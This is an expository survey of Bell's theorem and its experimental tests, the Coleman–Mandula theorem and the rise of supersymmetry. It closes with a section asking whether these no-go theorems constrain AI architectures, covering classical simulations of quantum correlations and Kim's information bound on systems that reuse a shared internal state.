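Making a local hidden-variable theory probabilistic does not let it exceed the CHSH bound of 2. Suppose the hidden variables fix only the probabilities of +1 and −1 on each side. Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026), in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*, point out that the remaining randomness can be treated as one more hidden variable. The results are then predetermined again, so the bound still holds. Contextuality lets Bohm's theory escape the Kochen–Specker theorem, but it is not enough to escape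 Bell's. According to Gill and colleagues, the CHSH inequality still follows when a theory includes variables for the measuring instruments in the way Marian Kupczynski suggests, although he argued that including them makes Bell's theorem fail. A theory can exceed 2 only if Alice's result depends on Bob's instrument as well as her own, or if the theory gives up some other premise.

### The premises

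The argument has four premises, although authors count and name them differently:

- Local causality: given the hidden variables, the probability of Alice's result depends on her own setting (her choice of measurement) and not on Bob's setting or result. The same holds for Bob.
- Free choice: the hidden variables have the same distribution whichever settings Alice and Bob choose.
- Single outcomes: each measurement has one definite result, which is the same for everyone.
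- No influence from the future: the settings do not affect what the particles were like earlier.

Write x and y for the two settings, a and b for the results and λ for the hidden variables. Local causality is then the condition

P(a, b | x, y, λ) = P(a | x, λ) × P(b | y, λ).

In 1984 Jon Jarrett divided this condition into two. The rules of probability already give P(a, b | x, y, λ) = P(a | b, x, y, λ) × P(b | x, y, λ). Outcome independence means that, given λ and both settings, Bob's result carries no further information about Alice's, so b drops out of the first factor. Parameter independence means that neither side's probabilities depend on the distant setting, so y drops out of the first factor and x out of the second.

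Quantum mechanics without hidden variables violates outcome independence. Even someone who knows the complete quantum state learns more about Bob's result from Alice's. Bohm's theory satisfies outcome independence, because its hidden variables and the settings already determine both results, but it violates parameter independence.

Many physicists call the combination of assumptions that Bell refuted "local realism" and conclude that one may keep locality by giving up realism, the view that measurements reveal properties that already exist. Del Santo and Gisin consider the phrase misleading, because locality and free choice are enough to derive Bell's inequalities. Gill and colleagues list a separate premise, counterfactual definiteness, which means that measurements nobody made would have had definite results, but they add that Bell later derived this premise from local causality. Hance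 (2019), in *Counterfactual restrictions and Bell's theorem*, argues that the premise is necessary, but that a theory can violate the inequalities by excluding only certain alternative choices of measurement. Denying that unmeasured results exist is coherent, but doesn't by itself restore local causality, because the inequalities also hold for local theories with random results.

### Theories that reject a premise

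Bohmian mechanics, the modern form of Bohm's theory, rejects local causality. In its favor, it keeps the quantum predictions and gives each measurement a single result. The main objection is that its instant influences between distant particles fit badly with relativity, in which observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. The theory therefore seems to need a preferred standard of simultaneity that no experiment can reveal. According to *Notes to Bell's Theorem* (Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony, 2024), people cannot use these influences to send signals, and a related limit prevents them from learning enough about the hidden state to predict results better than quantum mechanics does.

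The influence might be very fast rather than instant. One experiment with photons 18 km apart found that its speed, if it exists, is at least about ten thousand times that of light. Later experiments have raised this lower limit to five million times, under some assumptions. Del Santo and Gisin review a theorem that applies to any finite speed. With two particles, hidden influences at a finite speed can always explain the correlations. With three or four, some measurements can happen too close together in time for the influence to connect them, and the finite-speed theory then either contradicts quantum mechanics or allows people to send detectable signals faster than light. In the four-party version, a certain sum cannot exceed 7 in a finite-speed theory without such signals, but quantum mechanics predicts about 7.2. No one has yet tested this, though a test seems feasible.

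Superdeterminism rejects free choice. Its defenders point out that something in the shared past of the settings and the particles could correlate them without any influence between distant places. Tim Palmer's 2024 model, which Gill and colleagues discuss, is locally causal, and its hidden variable fixes the settings. Palmer denies that this involves a conspiracy. Critics reply that allowing such correlations would undermine ordinary experiments. If a random number generator's output may always be correlated with whatever the experimenter is about to measure, a randomized drug trial would prove nothing about the drug. According to Del Santo and Gisin, a weak correlation would not explain every quantum prediction either, because a contradiction with quantum mechanics follows even if the settings have only an arbitrarily small degree of independence from the hidden variables.

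The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, rejects the assumption that a measurement has a single outcome. When Alice measures her particle, both results occur, in different branches of the world, and the same happens when Bob measures his. The branches match up in the quantum proportions when the two meet to compare results, so nothing has to travel between them at the moment of measurement. This account needs no addition to the quantum equations. The usual objection is that if every combination of results occurs, it is hard to say what it means for one of them to have a probability of 85%. Defenders have offered several answers, but none is generally accepted.

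Retrocausal models let the settings influence the particles' earlier properties. An influence could then travel back along Alice's particle to the source and forward to Bob's without ever travelling faster than light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* traces the idea to a theory of radiation by John Wheeler and Richard Feynman, and to an objection that Olivier Costa de Beauregard, a student of de Broglie, had to the 1935 paper. Evans (2015), in *Retrocausality at no extra cost*, argues that someone who already thinks that past, present and future are equally real can accept such influences without any further conceptual commitment.

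The most developed retrocausal model is John Cramer's 1986 transactional interpretation, in which waves from the source meet waves that travel back in time from the detectors. In 2002 Tim Maudlin objected with a case in which the position of a later detector depends on whether an earlier one has registered the particle. The future that is supposed to help determine the earlier detector's result then depends on that result. Evans (2010), in *Causal Symmetry and the Transactional Interpretation*, thinks Maudlin found the theory's weak points but misidentified their cause.

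Retrocausal and superdeterministic models violate the same equation because in both the distribution of λ depends on the measurement settings. In retrocausal models the settings cause this dependence, while in superdeterministic models it results from a common cause.

Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens objected to all classical causal explanations of the correlations, whichever direction the causes run. The hidden links must be strong enough to violate Bell's inequality, yet cancel so exactly that no one can use them to send a message. Wood and Spekkens proved that a classical causal model can achieve this only if its parameters are finely tuned. *Quantum causal models, faithfulness and retrocausality* (2015) defends retrocausal explanations using Paul Näger's proposal that the fine-tuning could be stable, but concedes that the result constrains them. The objection resembles Mermin's complaint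 about contextual theories. It gives a reason to find classical causal explanations implausible but does not refute them.

### The experiments

Freedman and Clauser carried out the first test in 1972 with pairs of photons from calcium atoms, measuring polarization in place of spin. After 200 hours they found a violation of six standard deviations. A decade later, Alain Aspect's group, also with photons, measured S = 2.697 ± 0.015.

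These tests left two main loopholes. The locality loophole is open if a signal no faster than light could carry one side's setting to the other before the measurement there ends. The detection loophole is open if the detectors miss many particles. In a local theory, the hidden variables can then determine which particles go missing, so that the detected pairs violate the inequality although the full set of pairs does not. *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) gives this as the reason the early tests were not conclusive. Aspect's second experiment changed the settings while the photons were in flight, but in a regular pattern. Gregor Weihs and colleagues chose the settings at random in 1998, and other physicists closed the detection loophole with trapped ions in 2001. Nobody closed both loopholes in one experiment until 2015.

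All the experiments in the following table closed both loopholes. The p-value is the highest probability with which a local theory could have produced data at least as extreme as those observed.

| Test | Particles | Distance | p-value | Settings out of reach of the event that creates or confirms the entanglement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | Electrons in diamond | 1,280 m | 0.039 | Yes |
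| Vienna, 2015 | Photons | 58 m | 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ | Yes |
| Boulder, 2015 | Photons | 185 m | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| Munich, 2017 | Rubidium atoms | 398 m | 2.57 × 10⁻⁹ (disputed) | No |
| Zurich, 2023 | Superconducting circuits | 30 m | below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | No |

*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in Delft in which two distant electrons each emitted a photon towards a station between them. A trial counted only if a particular pattern of clicks at the station confirmed that the electrons were entangled. Lost photons therefore could not bias the sample, but the pattern was so rare that the group collected only 245 trials in 220 hours. They found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. The results had the desired relation in 196 trials, or 80%, while the maximum expected under a local theory is 75%. With so few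 trials, a local theory still had up to a 3.9% chance of doing as well.

The photon experiments produced far more data but lost about a quarter of the photons. That loss would have been too high for a test of the CHSH inequality with maximally entangled particles, which requires detecting about 83% of them. Both groups instead used less entangled photons and a related inequality, for which two thirds is enough in principle. In Boulder, background light raised the requirement to 72.5%, and Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues achieved about 75% (*A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, 2015). In Vienna, Giustina and colleagues obtained a p-value so small that they consider ordinary experimental error the real limit on confidence. The Munich p-value is less secure, since Gill and colleagues put the correct figure at about 7%.

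Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, connected two circuits through a 30-metre aluminium tube cooled to within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero. Each trial took 107.4 nanoseconds from the choice of setting to the recorded result, less than the 109.5 that light needs to cover the distance. They ran more than a million trials in about 20 minutes and found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033. The violation is much smaller than in Delft but statistically far more certain.

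None of these experiments can establish that the settings were chosen freely. In Delft, Vienna and Boulder, the experimenters generated the settings too late for any influence from the entangling event to reach them. This excludes hidden variables that first arise at that event, but not an earlier cause that affects both the particles and the settings. For that reason, Storz and colleagues did not attempt the same separation and relied on the known physics of their random number generators. Shalm and colleagues combined the output of two physical generators with bits from films, television shows and the digits of π, so a common cause would have had to account for all of them. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) describes a set of experiments for which about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices on 30 November 2016. Gill and colleagues mention the most radical option, which is to let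 events on opposite sides of the visible universe determine the settings. Each of these methods would require a stranger or older common cause, but none can exclude one, because earlier events could also have influenced the volunteers' choices and the starlight.

The experiments also assume that a result is definite once the electronics record it. If it became definite only later, an influence no faster than light would have time to cross between the two sides. This is called the collapse-locality loophole, and it is the subject of *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole* (2026). Experimenters can narrow the loophole by moving the two sides further apart, but this cannot address the many-worlds view that no single result ever becomes definite.

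### What the theorem closed and what it started

Bell's theorem and these experiments ended the search for local hidden variables of the kind that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had in mind. The derivation of the CHSH inequality does not use quantum mechanics, which helps explain why the theorem has lasted much better than von Neumann's argument. Von Neumann's premises concerned operators, and a hidden-variable theorist could decline to apply them, whereas Bell's premises are about what happens in two distant laboratories, where experimenters can check the resulting bound. Any theory that replaces quantum mechanics will have to account for the same measurements.

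Like other no-go theorems, Bell's refutes its premises only as a set. Choosing which one to drop takes further philosophical argument, as Del Santo and Cardelli (2018) point out in *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations*. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* illustrates this. Its three contributors agree on the proof and the data, but Richard Gill accepts irreducible, nonlocal randomness, Inge Helland keeps locality and gives up counterfactual definiteness, and Bart Jongejan proposes a geometric hidden-variable model that, he argues, reproduces the violation of Bell's inequality. Work on Bohmian mechanics or superdeterminism is consistent with Bell's theorem, so the theorem gives physicists no reason to stop it.

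Bell's theorem also started research unrelated to restoring hidden variables. In 1991 Artur Ekert proposed using it for cryptography. Suppose Alice and Bob want to turn their results into a secret key but do not trust the company that made their devices. The company could have loaded both devices with a list of predetermined results and kept a copy, but then S could not exceed 2. If Alice and Bob choose their settings at random, stop the devices from communicating and find S well above 2, no such list can have produced all the results. They can then calculate how much secrecy they have without opening the devices, which is why physicists call the method device-independent.

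An open loophole is now a security risk, because a dishonest manufacturer could exploit undetected particles to fake a violation. Practical use also requires a large violation and a high trial rate. Storz and colleagues expect to exceed 2.4 by losing fewer photons between their circuits. The same reasoning applies to certifying random numbers, and Shalm and colleagues planned to feed the output of their Boulder apparatus into a public source of randomness.

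Other physicists have used Bell's method to test different assumptions. In their review, Del Santo and Gisin describe a triangle of three parties, with a separate source of entangled particles for each pair. Each party makes one fixed measurement, so there are no settings to choose. If the three sources are independent, some of the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts still have no local explanation. This assumption replaces the free choice of settings, and it is just as hard to guarantee. Devices that remember earlier rounds and have coordinated slightly beforehand can imitate a common source, and no experiment can exclude this.

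Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved that the quantum state cannot only describe someone's incomplete knowledge of a system's real condition, if separately prepared systems have independent real conditions. Other physicists have dropped that premise and constructed models in which the quantum state does represent incomplete knowledge. Marc-Olivier Renou and colleagues proved that a version of quantum mechanics restricted to real numbers makes different predictions from the usual version, which uses complex numbers. Several experiments have since agreed with the usual version. But the proof assumes a mathematical rule for describing independent sources, and physicists now dispute whether a real-number theory has to follow it.

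A theorem by Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues concerns whether a measurement has a single outcome for everyone. Two observers in sealed laboratories each measure a particle, and two others outside either read the record or reverse the measurement and perform a different one. The premises are that each observed result is a fact for everyone, that the outside observers can freely choose what to do, and that a choice made in one place doesn't affect observed events far away. These premises are weaker than Bell's because they don't cover results that nobody observed. They still imply that a certain sum is at most 6, while quantum mechanics predicts up to about 7.345 if it applies to the observers themselves. So far experimenters have used only microscopic systems as the inside observers, and few people would say that such a system observes anything. Howard Wiseman and colleagues have proposed using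 a human-level AI that runs on a quantum computer, so that the outside observers could reverse its measurement. Del Santo and Gisin regard that experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future, and note that it would add another debatable premise, that the AI counts as an observer.

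## The Coleman–Mandula theorem and the rise of supersymmetry

In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved a no-go theorem about the symmetries of particles. Within four years, two physicists in Moscow had published a theory that evaded it. Their theory kept all five of the theorem's listed premises but dropped a mathematical assumption that was not on the list.

### Spacetime symmetries and internal symmetries

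A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Spacetime symmetries include moving an experiment, turning it, running it a day later or putting it on a steadily moving train. Together these changes form the Poincaré group. Internal symmetries exchange kinds of particle without changing places or times. Heisenberg introduced the standard example, isospin, in 1932. The strong force, which holds nuclei together, acts almost equally on protons and neutrons, so a theory of that force stays the same if every proton becomes a neutron and every neutron a proton.

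Physicists build continuous symmetries out of very small steps, and each kind of step has an operator called its generator. Momentum generates movement through space, and energy generates movement through time. Two generators A and B commute if their order makes no difference, so that their commutator, [A, B] = AB − BA, is zero. Physicists can combine a spacetime group with an internal group trivially, by making every generator of one commute with every generator of the other, but then neither group affects the other. In the 1960s they wanted a larger group in which some spacetime generators did not commute with some internal ones.

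One reason was that the neutron is about 0.14% heavier than the proton. A particle's energy and momentum determine its mass, so if the isospin generators commute with energy and momentum, turning a neutron into a proton cannot change the mass. Dardashti describes the hope that a group in which those generators did not commute with energy and momentum would explain the difference in mass.

The other reason was unification. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had sorted many newly discovered particles into families with an internal symmetry called SU(3). The members of a family differed in charge but had the same spin, because spin belongs to the spacetime symmetries. In 1964 several physicists proposed a larger symmetry, SU(6), which mixed SU(3) with spin. SU(6) combined a family of eight particles of spin 1/2 and a family of ten of spin 3/2 into a single family of 56 states (8 × 2 + 10 × 4,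 because a spin-1/2 particle has two spin states and a spin-3/2 particle has four). Mandula (2015), in *Coleman-Mandula theorem*, calls SU(6) strikingly successful at grouping particles. But it treated spin as conserved by itself, whereas particles in relativistic collisions can exchange spin for orbital angular momentum, and only the sum of the two is conserved. Physicists had difficulty constructing a relativistic version and began to prove that none could exist.

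### From McGlinn to Coleman and Mandula

W. D. McGlinn published the simplest proof in 1964. He assumed that the larger group has no generators beyond those of the two original groups, and that the internal generators commute with rotations and changes of velocity. He proved that they must then also commute with energy and momentum. The commutator of an internal generator with momentum must have a direction, as momentum does, and momentum is the only generator of that type available, so the commutator can only be momentum multiplied by a number. In the internal groups McGlinn considered, every generator can be built from commutators of internal generators. Two operations that only multiply by numbers always commute, so the number must be zero.

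Physicists questioned McGlinn's premises almost at once. Michel (1965), in *Relations Between Internal Symmetry and Relativistic Invariance*, reviewed the first proofs critically and proposed that the larger group doesn't contain the Poincaré group but reduces to it when one disregards the internal symmetries.

Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh dropped the restriction on additional generators in 1965. He considered every Lie algebra with finitely many generators that includes those of the Poincaré group. A Lie algebra is a set of generators in which the commutator of any two is also in the set. He found four ways to fit the Poincaré generators in, one of which leads to the trivial combination. The other three could allow real mixing, but he rejected them as physically unreasonable. One needs more than four independent directions of movement through spacetime.

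Coleman and Mandula wanted to cover infinitely many generators and any number of particles, so they asked about the symmetries of the S-matrix. For any particles that come together, the S-matrix gives the amplitudes, the numbers from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible outcome. Their theorem has five explicit premises:

- Relativity: the symmetry group of the S-matrix includes the Poincaré group.
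- Particle types: every particle has a positive mass, and only finitely many types are lighter than any given mass.
- Smoothness: when two particles bounce off each other, the amplitude is an analytic function of their energy and of the momentum they exchange. It varies so smoothly that if it is zero over any range, it is zero everywhere.
- Scattering: at almost all energies, any two particles that meet affect each other.
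- Form of the generators: each generator acts on the particles' momenta as a certain kind of integral operator.

Coleman and Mandula concluded that the symmetry group can only be a trivial combination of the Poincaré group and an internal group. They called their premise about the form of the generators "both technical and ugly", and hoped that more competent analysts would weaken or remove it. They defended the smoothness assumption by saying that most physicists believed it to be true of the real world, a claim that Dardashti thinks needed more discussion.

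A simplified case shows why additional symmetries conflict with scattering. Two identical particles collide head-on along the x axis, each with momentum of size p, and fly off in opposite directions at an angle θ to the axis. Conservation of energy and momentum allows any θ. Suppose a new spacetime symmetry also required the particles to conserve the sum of the squares of their momenta along the x axis. The sum is 2p² before the collision and 2p² cos² θ after it, so θ can only be 0° or 180°. The amplitude is then zero at all other angles, and because it varies smoothly with angle, it is zero at those two as well, so the particles never scatter. The full proof must also account for spin and particle type.

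Mandula uses examples to show that the premises about relativity and scattering are both necessary. Eugene Wigner's 1937 model of the nucleus mixes spin with isospin, but it isn't relativistic. Another model is relativistic and has an exact mixed symmetry, which applies to the bound states of two particles but not to collisions between those bound states.

### How far the theorem ended the search

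Dardashti calls the theorem the final blow to attempts to unify the two kinds of symmetry. The only exception he found was R. Mirman, who argued in 1969 that the impossibility theorems had no physical relevance. J. F. Cornwell replied to Mirman in 1971. Pelc and Horwitz write in *Generalization of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem to Higher Dimension* that the theorem destroyed the hope of describing the full variety of particles through symmetry. Physicists also lost one motive for the search when they learned that protons and neutrons consist of quarks, because the difference in mass no longer called for a new symmetry.

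The mathematics needed to evade the theorem was already in print. Ramond (2014) recounts in *SuSy* that Hironari Miyazawa published a symmetry in 1966 that put bosons and fermions in one family. Bosons, such as photons, have whole-number spin, while fermions, such as electrons, have half-integer spin. Miyazawa's symmetry was not relativistic, and Ramond considers it less compelling than SU(6) as an account of the known particles. *Symmetries and Mass Predictions of the Supersymmetric Quark Model* instead attributes the neglect of Miyazawa's work to field theorists' prejudice against SU(6). If that is right, the doubts about SU(6) that the no-go theorems formalised also kept physicists from noticing a way around those theorems.

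### Three discoveries of supersymmetry

Supersymmetry is a relativistic symmetry that turns bosons into fermions and fermions into bosons. Three groups discovered it independently.

In Moscow, Yuri Golfand showed his new student Evgeny Likhtman a set of relations between momentum, angular momentum and additional generators with spin. In *Around SuSy 1970*, Likhtman recalls checking in 1968 which such algebras were possible, then spending years looking for a theory of interacting particles that obeyed one of them. He solved the equations, which had about a dozen unknown constants, by hand. When one equation contradicted the others, he could not tell whether he had made an arithmetic mistake or the problem had no solution. He and Golfand published the result in 1971. According to *The discovery of supergravity and its early development* (2025), it attracted essentially no attention in the West.

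In 1972, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov were trying to explain why the neutrino appeared to have no mass. They suspected that it was a type of particle that appears when a symmetry breaks, which would require a symmetry whose generators carry spin. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino started from early string theory, where other physicists had found a symmetry between bosons and fermions in two dimensions. They extended it to four dimensions at CERN in 1973, and their papers brought supersymmetry to international attention.

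None of these groups set out to get around the Coleman–Mandula theorem, and Dardashti notes that none of the original papers cites it. Golfand is a partial exception, because he was at least interested in results of this kind. Castellani (2025), in *From Symmetry to Supersymmetry to Supergravity*, quotes a recollection that he had studied such extensions "wishing to come across new no-go theorems". Likhtman doesn't mention this motive and thinks that the many successes of symmetry in twentieth-century physics inspired Golfand. Wess and Zumino discussed the theorem only in a footnote to their second paper, where they remarked that their theory seemed to violate it and that this was apparently possible because its algebra was not an ordinary Lie algebra.

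### The premise that was not on the list

Coleman and Mandula assumed that the generators of a symmetry form a Lie algebra, which is defined by commutators. Supersymmetry uses a graded Lie algebra, a generalisation that mathematicians had known since the mid-1950s. It has even generators, which behave as in an ordinary Lie algebra, and odd generators, which change bosons into fermions or back. For two odd generators, the algebra specifies the anticommutator, {A, B} = AB + BA, instead of the commutator, and the result is an even generator. The operators X and Y for an electron's spin along perpendicular axes satisfy XY = −YX, so their anticommutator is zero even though they don't commute.

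Consider one boson and one fermion of equal mass, at rest. Let Q turn the boson into the fermion, and give zero when it acts on the fermion. Let Q† do the reverse. Starting from the boson, Q†Q leads to the fermion and back, while QQ† gives zero. Starting from the fermion, QQ† leads to the boson and back, while Q†Q gives zero. So for either particle,

{Q, Q†} = QQ† + Q†Q = 1.

For several particles, this anticommutator gives the number of particles. That number adds up from one particle to the next, as Coleman and Mandula's proof requires of a conserved quantity. The commutator doesn't, because it contains a term that multiplies the number of bosons by the number of fermions, so an algebra restricted to commutators cannot include Q. In the full relativistic theory, the anticommutator of the odd generators gives energy and momentum. Exchanging a boson for a fermion and back is therefore connected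 with movement through space and time, the sort of link between particle type and spacetime that the theorem seemed to forbid.

In Dardashti's five-part scheme, this is a change of representation. Castellani thinks physicists could work out the only way around the theorem from its precise wording, but that is easier to see in hindsight. According to Dardashti, the explicit premises did not lead anyone to try weakening them, and the groups that found the way out were working on other problems. Von Neumann had written down the assumption that averages add, so Hermann could object to it within three years. But a critic who checked each of Coleman and Mandula's five premises could have accepted them all and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

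Physicists have evaded other theorems in similar ways. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists cannot use a lattice, the grid of points that represents spacetime in many computer calculations, to simulate neutrinos or other fermions whose left- and right-handed forms behave differently. David Kaplan found a way to do it in 1992 by adding a dimension to the lattice, and Yigal Shamir developed the method further. Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten proved in 1980 that the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, cannot consist of smaller particles in a relativistic quantum field theory. Dardashti lists several kinds of theory to which this result does not apply, including string theory and massive gravity, which drops the theorem's assumption that the graviton has no mass.

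### The limits on supersymmetry

In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius worked out which graded Lie algebras a relativistic theory can have. Their proof applies the Coleman–Mandula theorem to the even generators, for which it still holds. The anticommutator of an odd generator with its Hermitian conjugate is a nonzero even generator with twice the spin. The only even generator that fits is the energy-momentum four-vector, which counts as spin 1, so every odd generator must have spin 1/2. The odd generators must also commute with energy and momentum.

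This last condition means that supersymmetry did not achieve everything physicists had wanted in the 1960s. It puts particles of different spin in one family, but they all have the same mass. *Concepts of Symmetry in the Work of Wolfgang Pauli* (2008) points out that it therefore cannot account for differences in mass within a family. Internal symmetries still commute with the whole Poincaré group, and a relativistic SU(6) is still impossible. The new theorem started from the wider class of algebras that Coleman and Mandula had overlooked, and it ruled out most of the possibilities that supersymmetry had opened.

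### The search for superpartners

Supersymmetry is a consistent theory, but experiments are needed to determine whether it describes nature. If it held exactly, every known particle would have a superpartner with the same mass and a spin that differs by 1/2. Experimenters would already have found a partner as light as the electron, so if nature is supersymmetric, something must break the symmetry and make the partners heavier.

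*The Inception, the Concept and the Second Life of Supersymmetry* (Shifman, 2022) explains why many physicists expected superpartners to have masses of a few hundred GeV, several hundred times the mass of a proton. Without superpartners, quantum effects should push the Higgs boson's mass up towards 10¹⁹ GeV unless other quantities cancel them with extraordinary precision. Superpartners of moderate mass would cancel these effects naturally, and the lightest could also have made up dark matter. Theorists wrote tens of thousands of papers on such models, but the Large Hadron Collider at CERN found no superpartners in the expected range. Castellani reported in April 2025 that no one had detected any.

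Heavier superpartners may still exist. Castellani compares them to the Higgs boson, which theorists proposed in 1964 and experimenters observed only in 2012. But the heavier the partners are, the less they help explain the Higgs boson's mass, which was a main reason for expecting them. Shifman thinks physicists should give up that expectation for now. He still defends work on supersymmetry because it has given theorists exact solutions they had never expected to find for some four-dimensional theories with strong forces.

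## Do the Bell and Kochen–Specker theorems limit AI architectures?

The Coleman–Mandula theorem is about particle collisions and has no evident bearing on computers. The Bell and Kochen–Specker theorems are more general. They concern questions, answers and what each answer may depend on, and several researchers have applied them to AI. Each theorem rules out certain patterns of answers from a classical machine (one that works without quantum effects) only when parts of the machine lack certain information, so neither prevents such a machine from reproducing quantum statistics.

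The Mermin–Peres square illustrates this for the Kochen–Specker theorem. A program that supplies one row or column on request can get every product right if its value for Z₁Z₂ depends on which one was requested, as in a contextual theory. The task becomes impossible only if each value must come from a part of the program that doesn't receive the rest of the request.

Bell's theorem does limit one kind of classical design. Two classical computers that must answer before any signal can pass between them cannot do as well in the CHSH test as machines that share entangled particles. But ordinary AI tasks have no such deadline, and engineers connect the parts of a system so that they can exchange information.

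### Theories of nature and machines people can build

In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro separates two questions about Bell's theorem. In what he calls the theoretical context, the question is whether a locally causal theory could describe nature. In the practical context, it is whether someone could build a classical machine that produces the same results. A theory that explains the results by hidden coordination between particles is too contrived to take seriously, but such coordination is unobjectionable in a machine because someone designed it to produce those results.

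His main example is a three-particle relative of Bell's theorem, which Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger (GHZ) published in 1989. Alice, Bob and Charlie each receive one of three entangled particles and measure either X or Y, always getting +1 or −1. Write XYY for the product of the three results when Alice measures X and the other two measure Y. Quantum mechanics predicts with certainty that

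XYY = YXY = YYX = +1, and XXX = −1.

Suppose instead that every particle carried predetermined results for both measurements. If we multiply XYY, YXY and YYX, each person's Y value occurs twice and cancels. Only the three X values remain, so XXX would have to be +1. In principle, a single trial can expose the contradiction, whereas a violation of Bell's inequality shows up only in the statistics of many trials. Several physicists have called the GHZ argument the more powerful refutation for this reason.

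A classical machine can still produce the GHZ results. Cuffaro describes a scheme by T. E. Tessier and colleagues in which three boxes share three random signs, R₁, R₂ and R₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. For X and Y measurements, the boxes give the following outputs.

| Measurement | Alice's box | Bob's box | Charlie's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −R₂R₃ | R₂ | R₃ |
| Y | −R₁R₂R₃ | R₁R₂ | R₁R₃ |

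In each of the four products, every sign that appears at all appears twice, so all four products equal −1. Quantum mechanics predicts −1 for XXX but +1 for the other three. One bit of communication is enough to correct this. Bob's box sends Alice's box a bit indicating whether it measured Y, and Alice's box flips the sign of its result if either box measured Y. All four products then match quantum mechanics, and the remaining combinations of X and Y give +1 and −1 equally often, as they should. For *n* particles, *n* − 2 bits are enough.

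In 2003, Ben Toner and Dave Bacon showed that one bit of communication is enough to reproduce the quantum results for two particles with opposite spins, whatever the measurement directions. The two boxes share two random unit vectors, **l**₁ and **l**₂. Alice's box outputs −1 if **l**₁ is within 90° of her measurement direction and +1 otherwise. It then sends Bob's box one bit indicating whether **l**₂ would have given the same output. If so, Bob's box adds the two vectors, and otherwise it subtracts **l**₂ from **l**₁. Bob's box outputs +1 if the resulting vector is within 90° of his measurement direction and −1 otherwise. The average product of the outputs is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. This is exactly the quantum value, so the boxes reach 2.83 in the CHSH test.

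The boxes don't refute Bell's theorem, because Bob's answer depends on a message from Alice's side. In the loophole-free experiments, physicists recorded each result before such a message could arrive. But anyone who compares two results has to bring them together first, and Cuffaro points out that the message can travel between the boxes during that time without exceeding the speed of light.

### What the imitation costs

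Cuffaro judges whether a machine is plausible by how many resources it needs. He imagines a man called Ray who shows visitors a sealed box and says it contains a quantum computer. As evidence, Ray has it run a calculation that he says depends on a GHZ state. A sceptic can reply with a blueprint for a classical box that would do the same. If the classical box would need only slightly more resources than a quantum device, Ray's demonstration doesn't show that his box is quantum. If it would need an enormous amount, Ray can fairly answer that no one could have built it.

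Computer scientists usually distinguish requirements that grow polynomially, like *n*² or *n*³, from those that grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ. For 50 particles, the GHZ scheme needs 48 bits of communication, whereas a requirement of 2⁵⁰ bits would be about a million billion.

The scheme covers only measurements at right angles to each other, such as X and Y. For measurements in arbitrary directions on three or more particles, Cuffaro cites Tessier's 2004 estimate that such a model would probably need an unbounded number of bits. He concludes that no one could plausibly build a classical machine for that task. The all-or-nothing GHZ contradiction is therefore irrelevant in the practical context, and the statistical results that physicists considered weaker are the ones that matter.

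The estimate concerns one type of model, so it doesn't prove that every classical simulation needs large computing resources. Needing large resources is a reason to use a quantum computer to simulate highly entangled particles. It is irrelevant to the design of a system for translating text or driving a car unless designers can show that the task requires such a simulation.

### Kim's bound on systems that reuse an internal state

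The most direct attempt to derive a limit on AI from contextuality is a paper that Song-Ju Kim has revised several times in 2026. In the first version, Kim called contextuality inevitable when a system reuses a single internal state in different contexts, and he titled the second version a no-go theorem. The current version, *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (Kim, 2026), states that the result does not rule out a classical representation of context-sensitive behaviour.

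"Context" has a wider meaning here than in the Kochen–Specker theorem. It can be any circumstance that changes a response, such as an instruction or a reward. Write C for the context, S for the system's internal state and O for its output. Kim considers a system whose output mechanism has no direct access to C. Instead, an auxiliary variable M, such as a control setting, carries whatever the mechanism needs to know about the context. For someone who knows S and M, the context then gives no further information about the output. Under that condition,

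I(C; O | S) ≤ I(C; M | S) ≤ H(M | S).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. I(C; O | S) is the average amount by which learning the context reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the state. Kim proves the bound from standard identities of information theory, by calculating in two ways how much M and O together reveal about C to someone who knows S. If that person learns M first, O adds nothing, so the total is I(C; M | S). If they learn O first, the total is I(C; O | S) plus whatever M adds, which cannot be negative. So M must carry at least I(C; O | S) bits about the context, and it cannot carry more than its own entropy.

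Kim works through an example with invented numbers. People in a memory test say whether an item is "old" or "new". Some have a financial incentive to answer "old" freely and others to answer it cautiously, and the two incentives are equally common. Given the same strength of memory, people answer "old" 80% of the time under one incentive and 20% under the other. Someone who doesn't know the incentive finds both answers equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. For someone who knows it, the uncertainty is

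−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.7219 bits.

The difference is 0.2781 bits, and M has to carry at least that much information about the incentive. The simplest choice is to make M a copy of the incentive, which takes one full bit.

A designer can accommodate the effect of the incentive in any of three ways, and the bound applies to only one of them.

| Design | In the memory test | Does the bound apply? |
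|---|---|---|
| Richer state | The internal state records the incentive along with the strength of memory | No |
| Direct access | The rule that produces the answer also reads the incentive | No |
| Auxiliary variable | The state records only the strength of memory, and a separate setting reflects the incentive | Yes |

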